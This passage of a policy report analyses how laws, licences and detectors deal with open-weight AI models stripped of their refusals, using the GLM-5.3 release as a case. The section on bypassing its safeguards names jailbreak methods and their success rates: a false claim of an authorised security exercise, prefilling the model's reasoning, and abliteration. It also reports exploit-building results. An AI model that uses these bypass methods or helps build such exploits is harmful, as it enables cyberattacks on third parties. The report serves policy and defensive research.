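Google dropped these restrictions for its newest models in April 2026. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the models would use the Apache 2.0 licence and that developers could build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Apache 2.0 requires people who distribute a modified version to include the licence, preserve existing notices and state which files they changed. It does not restrict what they use the model for or require them to keep its refusals. Someone can therefore remove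 Gemma 4's refusals and publish the result without breaking the licence, as long as they meet those requirements.

Mistral's research licence allows people to use and modify the models it covers, and their derivatives, only for non-commercial research. It contains no rule about safety behaviour, so a student who removes a model's safeguards for a personal research project could comply with it. A commercial company can't sell access to a derivative or distribute one for free, even if the derivative is safe. A different Mistral licence, reproduced on Hugging Face, gives people broad rights to modify a model but withdraws them if their company's monthly revenue exceeds $20 million.

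A complaint under such a licence may do nothing about the missing safeguards. In *Legal issue(s)* (patrickvonplaten, 2024), a user told the uploader of a Mistral model on Hugging Face to add the missing research licence and restrict access, or take the model down. The uploader replied that the licence had been added. An uploader of a model stripped of its safeguards could resolve the same complaint by adding the licence.

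Developers may also have trouble enforcing restrictions against people they never dealt with. Google's and Mistral's terms apply regardless of where someone obtained the model, and treat using it as acceptance. A court might still ask whether a person who downloaded a mislabelled copy had agreed to anything. The developer could rely on copyright instead, but it is not clear that copyright protects weights, since a training program produces them.

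### When European law applies

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a person who modifies such a model can become a provider. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the cutoff is instead a third of a fixed threshold, which is higher for the most powerful models.

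Very few stripped models would come close. A common estimate for the computation used in training is six operations per parameter for each token. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the original training and the threshold would be:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

7.2 × 10²³ / 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take:

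6 × 8 billion × 5 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is a millionth of the threshold. Abliteration falls even further below it because it involves no training. The measure is a sensible way to spare small companies a large developer's paperwork, but it has little to do with how dangerous a change is.

A modifier who did exceed the threshold would have to document the modification and summarise the training data, among other duties. The Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties. Providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test their models and reduce those risks, even if they publish the weights. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. For a stripped model, its powers mostly concern the original developer.

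The Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company that substantially modifies one of these systems, or gives another system a high-risk purpose, can become that system's provider, however little computation the change took. Someone who uploads a general chatbot with its refusals removed has not necessarily done either.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal content that it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it does. It must provide a way for people to report content, and a valid report should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. If a careful host could recognise the illegality from the report without a detailed legal examination, the report counts as giving it knowledge. The host must then tell the person who reported the content what it has decided. If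 it removes or restricts the upload, it must also give the uploader its reasons.

These duties concern illegal content, and EU law does not generally make it illegal to publish a model that answers harmful questions. Even if a researcher sent Hugging Face an analysis proving that someone had abliterated a model, the Act would not require the company to remove the model. The analysis would matter more if a national law banned the model. The Act also bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store, so it does not oblige a hub to run the detectors described earlier.

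### The UK offence for image generators

The UK has taken a more direct approach to models used to create child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic material of this kind. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating such images, or in helping someone create them, and to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for this purpose. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

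The Act received royal assent on April 29, 2026, according to the government's page *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but not all of it came into force then. The government's legislation site still labels section 72 "Prospective" and lists no outstanding change that would bring it into force, though the site's texts may not be fully up to date. Based on the published text, prosecutors can't yet use the new offence. Existing laws against making and possessing the images themselves still apply.

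The Act also creates offences for tools that generate fake intimate images. The Home Office published police guidance on these offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, in October 2026.

Section 72 concerns images and depends on what the maker built or adapted the tool for, so it would not normally cover a language model that someone modified to stop refusing requests. An adapter trained on abuse images to produce more of them is a much clearer case than a general image model that can produce them.

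### What a signature could prove

The next table compares what someone would have to prove under each rule with what technical evidence could contribute.

| Rule | What someone must prove | Who enforces it | Use of a technical signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma terms, before Gemma 4 | The model comes from a covered Gemma model, and a person bound by the terms broke them | Google | Supports ancestry and the removal of refusals, but not who did it |
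| Mistral research licence | The model comes from a covered Mistral model, and someone used it outside non-commercial research | Mistral AI | Supports ancestry only |
| Apache 2.0 | Someone distributed a derivative without the required notices | The copyright holder | Supports ancestry if the notices are missing |
| EU AI Act, rule for modifiers | The modification used enough computation, and the modifier supplied the model in the EU | European Commission | A large weight change may justify questions, but does not measure computation |
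| EU Digital Services Act | The host knew about specific illegal content and failed to act, or mishandled a report | National regulators, and the Commission for very large platforms | Helps only if another law makes the model illegal |
| UK section 72, once in force | A person made, adapted, possessed, supplied or offered a tool made or adapted for creating abuse images | Police and prosecutors | May help an expert explain how someone adapted the model |

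A signature could be useful evidence in court without being conclusive. An expert could present a lineage score alongside upload records, and the other side's expert could repeat the test if both had the same files. The comparison would require an attested reference.

The error rate would be harder to establish. Thakur and Khoury's method compares the original with n independent models, and the chance that another unrelated model scores higher than all of them is at most 1/(n + 1). The Llama-2 test used seven independent models, which puts that limit at 12.5%. An expert could reasonably be much more confident than this figure suggests, because even Code Llama scored hundreds of times higher than any unrelated model. But the formal guarantee alone would not satisfy a criminal court. Thakur and Khoury describe the score as "not a legal determination" and recommend combining it with release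 records and human review.

Evidence that someone removed a model's refusals is weaker. The audit that compares an upload with its original wrongly flagged about 11% of benign derivatives. An expert could show the effect more directly by giving both models the same harmful prompts and comparing their answers. Neither test would show why the maker changed the model, though the upload page might.

### When the people involved are in different countries

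Suppose someone in Brazil strips the safeguards from an older Gemma model and uploads it to a hub run by an American company, and a person in England downloads it. Under Google's terms, any dispute goes to the courts of Santa Clara County, California. If Google won there, it might still need a Brazilian court to enforce the judgment. If the original were a Mistral model under the research licence, the dispute would go to the courts in Paris. The cost of suing a hobbyist who couldn't pay damages would be hard to justify.

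EU law can apply to companies outside the EU. The AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and the Digital Services Act covers hosts that serve people in the EU. A host with no office there must appoint a legal representative. Regulators can therefore deal with a large hub much more easily than with an anonymous uploader, but the hub has a duty to remove a model only if the model is illegal.

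The UK offence covers possession, so prosecutors will not need to identify a model's foreign maker once section 72 is in force. They will be able to bring a case against a person in England for having an image generator that somebody adapted to create child abuse images. They will still have to find that person, and the police get no alert when someone keeps a private copy on their computer.

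## Is detection worth more as deterrence or as prevention?

A detector can help a hub prevent harm by finding stripped models to delete, and it can help deter people from making them if they fear a penalty. A detector that is good for one purpose can be useless for the other.

### Punishment, denial and the chance of being caught

The political scientist Glenn Snyder described two kinds of deterrence in *Deterrence and Defense*, a 1961 book on military strategy. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards, as a shop does when it prosecutes thieves. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack would fail or gain too little, as a shop does when it keeps its watches in a locked case.

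A hub that closes the accounts of people who upload stripped models deters by punishment, which requires it to find the model and its uploader. Developers can deter by denial if they train a model to resist harmful fine-tuning, and this requires no monitoring. A strong enough defence also counts as prevention, because it stops people who try anyway.

In a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Making a long prison sentence even longer seems to add little deterrence. His evidence comes from ordinary crime and policing, and nobody has run a similar study on people who modify AI models, but huge fines would probably do little to deter them if they thought they wouldn't be caught.

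### Who could a detector deter?

In a simple model of deterrence, a person acts when:

B > C + pF

Suppose someone considering a harmful act expects a benefit B, a cost of acting C, and a chance p of a penalty of size F. They stop once p rises above (B − C) / F. In this formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling F. Nagin's findings suggest that people respond more to p, so the formula probably makes harsh penalties look more effective than they are.

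The next table applies the formula to three kinds of people who might strip a model. All the amounts are illustrative.

| Who strips the model | Benefit | Cost | Penalty | Chance of a penalty needed to deter them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who publishes under a known name | $500 | $50 | $2,000 | 22.5% |
| Company that sells access to stripped models | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $5,000,000 | 14% |
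| Criminal who never uploads anything | $20,000 | $200 | $500,000 | 4% |

The hobbyist's benefit is mostly reputation, and the penalty is losing an account with years of work on it. Suppose a hub detects 90% of stripped models and closes the account in a third of those cases. The chance of a penalty is then 30%, the expected total cost is $650, and the hobbyist doesn't publish. If the hub has the same detector but closes the account in only a tenth of those cases, the chance falls to 9%, the expected total cost falls to $230, and the hobbyist publishes.

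The hobbyist could also publish from a throwaway account. The benefit might fall to $200, because nobody would know whom to credit, but losing the account would cost only about $20. Publishing would be worthwhile even if the hub closed every such account. Stricter enforcement might therefore lead some makers to publish anonymously instead of stopping, and investigators would no longer have their names.

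The company advertises what it sells, so anyone can already identify it. If no law forbids the service, the chance of a penalty is close to zero however good detectors become. A new law with a 50% chance of enforcement would raise the expected cost to $2.8 million, far more than the company earns. Banks and payment firms could have a similar effect by refusing to serve it, as payment processors did when they pushed Civitai to ban models of real people.

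The criminal downloads an official model, removes its safeguards at home and uses it for fraud. Nobody else ever has the modified weights, so scanning weights can't detect this person, and raising the penalty wouldn't make scanning a deterrent. The criminal could be deterred by a smaller chance of a penalty than anyone else in the table, but scanning adds nothing to that chance.

Police might still catch the criminal for the fraud itself. If the chance of that is 2%, the expected total cost is $10,200 and the fraud looks worthwhile. At 4%, the expected cost is $20,200, slightly more than the benefit. Spending on fraud investigations could therefore deter this person even though scanning models could not.

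Built-in defences instead make stripping more expensive. An extra $600 would deter the hobbyist, even on a private machine, but deterring the criminal would take almost $20,000. In independent tests, most of these defences failed against longer or slightly altered training, which costs far less than $20,000.

### How much harm can removal prevent?

Even if nobody is deterred, a hub can prevent some harm by deleting what it finds. The share of harm it averts is roughly:

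A = w × d × r × n

Here w is the share of harm that comes from models passing through a watched channel, such as a hub that scans uploads. The detection rate is d, r is the share of detected models that the hub removes before anyone copies them, and n is the share of users who then fail to find a substitute.

Suppose w is 60%, d is 90%, r is 30% and n is 20%. Removal would then avert 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 3.2% of the harm. The 90% was measured in the audit that compared uploads with their originals, and the other figures are illustrative. The table shows the effect of setting each factor to 100% in turn.

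| Change | Share of harm averted |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| The detector finds every stripped model | 3.6% |
| Every stripped model passes through a watched channel | 5.4% |
| The hub removes every detected model before anyone copies it | 10.8% |
| No user finds a substitute | 16.2% |

A perfect detector would improve the result by less than half a percentage point. The smallest factor limits the result most, because the product can't exceed it. With n at 20%, a hub could watch everything, detect everything and delete it instantly, and 80% of the harm would still occur. For small models, n may be even lower, since a replacement takes minutes to make.

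These are shares of harm, so a few very dangerous users can matter more than thousands of curious ones. Suppose amateurs and skilled criminals each cause half of the harm. Suppose also that amateurs get 90% of their models from the hub and 40% of them give up when one is removed, while criminals get 10% from the hub and 5% give up. With the same detection and copying rates as before, removal would avert about 10% of the amateurs' harm and 0.1% of the criminals'. The case for taking models down therefore depends mostly on how much harm amateurs can do.

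A provider that fine-tunes a closed model on its own servers can prevent much more of the harm. All harmful fine-tuning of that model passes through the provider, and nobody can copy a model that the provider withholds, so w and r are both 100%. If the provider matched the 56% detection rate of the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested, and half of the refused customers found no substitute, it would avert 1 × 0.56 × 1 × 0.5, or 28%, of the harm. That is almost nine times as much as the hub would prevent with a better detector, because the provider acts before release.

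### What GLM-5.3 could do

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a useful test of these calculations because it is openly available and unusually good at cyberattacks. Z.ai trained it to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On August 14, 2026, the company announced that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and that only selected security partners would have access until then.

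Anthropic examined the model after its release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted security teams because of its hacking ability.

One test, ExploitBench, uses known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), compared with 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview. The gap is small enough to be due to chance. On 100 other tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, never did.

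Anthropic also had a researcher use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser for a day. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) notes that the browser was a local copy and that all testing was done in isolated environments.

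Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open ones. But other evaluators also found the model unusually capable. According to Blanco, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the best American models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a longer gap using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

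The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 longer tasks that involved several stages of an attack. The model finished 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A single success is weak evidence that the model is reliable, but an attacker can keep trying until an attempt works.

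### Bypassing its safeguards without changing the weights

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and Blanco breaks the figures down by technique. Telling the model it was taking part in an authorised security exercise worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of its reasoning, so that it continued as if it had already decided to help, worked 92% of the time. An abliterated version complied every time.

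These tests ran no code, so they measure whether the model complied, not whether its help would have worked. Anthropic reports that none of the techniques succeeded against its own safeguarded models. That comparison partly reflects access to the weights, since outsiders can't abliterate a model without them.

Only abliteration leaves a signature in the weights. Someone who lies to the model, or starts its reasoning for it, is using the official file, so a weight scanner would find no changes. If a hub deleted every abliterated copy of GLM-5.3, a user who knew the reasoning trick could download Z.ai's own release and, judging by these tests, get help 92% of the time instead of 100%. Almost all such users would find a substitute, so a weight scanner could prevent almost none of the harm they cause.

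Abliteration is still convenient, because the user doesn't need to know any tricks. Anthropic's edit cut refusals from more than 90% to about 3% on one standard set of harmful prompts, 2% on another and 12% on a third, with almost no loss of ability. According to Blanco, its first attempt took about 2,200 GPU-hours, worth around $4,400. Vonk estimates that removing the safeguards costs about $1,200. Either amount might discourage a hobbyist, but several developers published abliterated versions within days of the release, so most people who wanted one didn't have to pay to make it.

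### Has the model caused serious harm?

On October 6, 2026, the AI researcher and writer Nathan Lambert argued that fears about open models and cyberattacks were exaggerated. He wrote that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime without causing a sudden jump in risk.

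Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after "Black October", a run of serious software flaws and reported hacks. He largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He also had second thoughts about having said the world would be "fine", since companies now face an expensive and difficult change in how they maintain software.

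Lambert's best argument is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. To hurt someone with it, a criminal would still have to put the page online and get people to visit before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw. These steps give defenders time to respond, and defenders can use the same model to find flaws first.

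The lack of publicly attributed attacks is weaker evidence. A person who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no record with any AI company, and victims usually can't tell which model wrote the code that attacked them. If investigators had a 5% chance of linking each attack to the model, the chance that they would link none of ten serious attacks to it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 50 attacks, it falls to about 8%. On these illustrative numbers, a month with no attributed attacks makes a large wave of attacks unlikely but is only weak evidence against there having been ten.

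According to Blanco, Lambert also pointed out that public reports mostly link existing attacks to closed models rather than open ones. This could be because criminals prefer closed models, which are generally more capable. But the companies that run closed models can see how customers use them and publish reports on misuse, while nobody can monitor private copies of GLM-5.3 in the same way. Closed models would therefore dominate public reports even if criminals used both kinds equally.

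A month later, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) gave a longer list of incidents, including a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at several software companies, among them the password manager 1Password. The Binance loss was already in the news when Lambert wrote his second post. The article doesn't connect any of these incidents to GLM-5.3, and some other items are ordinary outages, such as one caused by a router upgrade. The list shows that cybersecurity was in a bad state by the end of November, but it doesn't settle who was right about open models.

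The lack of public reports weakens deterrence, whatever the true number of attacks. If nobody has publicly linked a serious attack to a private copy of GLM-5.3, let alone caught the person behind it, a would-be attacker has good reason to think the chance of a penalty is low.

### What openly sold models reveal about deterrence

The open sale of stripped models is more direct evidence of how little deterrence there is at present. Abliteration AI, for example, sells its stripped version of GLM-5.3 and takes payments through a website that carries its name. This suggests it expects no serious penalty, which is reasonable because current law mostly doesn't forbid what it does.

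Publishers who release models for free seem equally undeterred. After Hugging Face removed Audnai's GLM-5.3 derivative for offensive hacking, Audnai kept offering other stripped models under the same name. Apparently, either losing one upload was too small a penalty to change its behaviour, or it judged another removal unlikely.

This evidence includes only the people who weren't deterred. A large cloud company that considered selling stripped models and decided against it would not appear in it. Some sellers may also believe they are doing nothing wrong, since security researchers are among their customers. But if detection were deterring many makers, more of them would probably hide their names or describe their models vaguely, and thousands still advertise openly.

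A government could deter commercial services fairly easily if it wanted to. They have owners, bank accounts and customers who would notice if they disappeared. They also run the model on their own machines, so a law could require them to verify their customers' identities and keep records of use. Some customers would move to private hardware, but fewer could do so for a model as large as GLM-5.3, which needs expensive equipment, than for a small model that runs on a laptop.

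### Warning users and measuring the spread

Detection can be useful even if it doesn't lead to anyone being punished or stopped. A business that builds a customer-service chatbot on a downloaded model will usually want to know if the model no longer refuses harmful requests. Tse and colleagues point out that a flaw in one popular model can spread to the many products built on it. A developer who runs a closed model can fix it for everyone at once, but each business using an open-weight model has to install the fix itself, so someone first has to tell it about the problem.

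False alarms do much less damage when a business receives a private warning about a model than when a hub closes accounts. The business can spend a few minutes testing the model and carry on if it passes. The user and the hub also want the same thing, though a dishonest uploader could still disguise the model.

Detection can also show how quickly stripped models spread. This doesn't require a correct verdict on each model, because a researcher can adjust the total for known errors. If f is the share of models that a detector flags, t is its detection rate and e is its false-positive rate, then:

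true share = (f − e) / (t − e)

Suppose a researcher scans 1,000 derivatives of one popular model and the detector flags 400. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 11%, the true share of stripped models is (0.40 − 0.11) / (0.90 − 0.11), or about 37%. In the audit that produced these rates, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 3% to 22%, which would put the share between 26% and 43%. That range is narrow enough to tell whether stripping has become common for that model.

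The method fails when stripped models are rare. If 0.4% of the models on a whole hub were stripped, the same detector would flag about 11.3% of all models there. A researcher who believed the false-positive rate was 10% instead of 11% would estimate that 1.6% were stripped, four times the actual share. A researcher who believed it was 12% would get a negative estimate. Researchers would therefore learn more from scanning the derivatives of a few powerful models than from scanning everything.

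Such counts exclude private copies, but they can still give useful information about a new release, such as how many days pass before the first stripped version appears, how much ability that version keeps, and how many people copy it.

### Using the results before the next release

The developer of the next model can use those answers before it releases the weights. If volunteers stripped the last model within days, the developer should assume that the public will soon have a stripped version of the next one. It can make such a version itself and test its capabilities. If the results are too dangerous, the developer can withhold the weights so that nobody outside the company can strip them. This prevents misuse even by criminals who never upload anything.

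Evaluators had given Z.ai some warning before GLM-5.3. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on July 8, found the earlier model about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. It described GLM-5.2's safeguards and security as mixed. Five weeks later, Z.ai announced its two-week delay of GLM-5.3. The delay shows that testing can change a developer's plans, but Anthropic's results suggest that the delay did not produce safeguards that could withstand simple tricks.

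Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, have since set out how developers of the most capable open-weight models should make these decisions. Their framework adapts an earlier one whose safety steps often rely on a developer's ability to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. They identify the steps that stop working once the weights are public and replace them with measures that don't depend on the developer's control.

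The framework sets red lines, which are outcomes a developer must not allow, and yellow lines, which are early signs that it needs stronger precautions. The developer judges how close a model is to either by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could cope with the result. Because nobody can restrict an open-weight model after its release, Tse and colleagues want dangerous abilities to trigger precautions at a lower level than in a closed model. The same reasoning favours waiting when test results are unclear.

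They expect much of the remaining oversight to move from the developer to people and companies further along the chain, including model hubs and companies that run models for customers. For hubs and these companies, the framework favours scanning, labelling and reporting what they find. They also cite a recommendation from TC260, a Chinese standards body, that developers and open-source communities cooperate more closely on disclosing risks and defining prohibited uses. For example, a hub could tell a developer how soon stripped copies of its last model appeared.

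The framework looks too optimistic about who will misuse the largest open-weight models. Tse and colleagues argue that misuse will mostly involve well-resourced groups, because these models take substantial computing power and skill to fine-tune and run. But one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards for everyone, and services such as Abliteration AI rent out the result to people who have neither the hardware nor the skill. Blanco reports that in Anthropic's tests, turning a publicly known flaw into a working exploit with GLM-5.3 cost $20.40. A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore consider what an amateur could do with a rented version that has no safeguards.

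Assessments can also come too late to affect a model's release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after that model was released, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, when people could already download the weights. Both reports could still inform decisions about later models.
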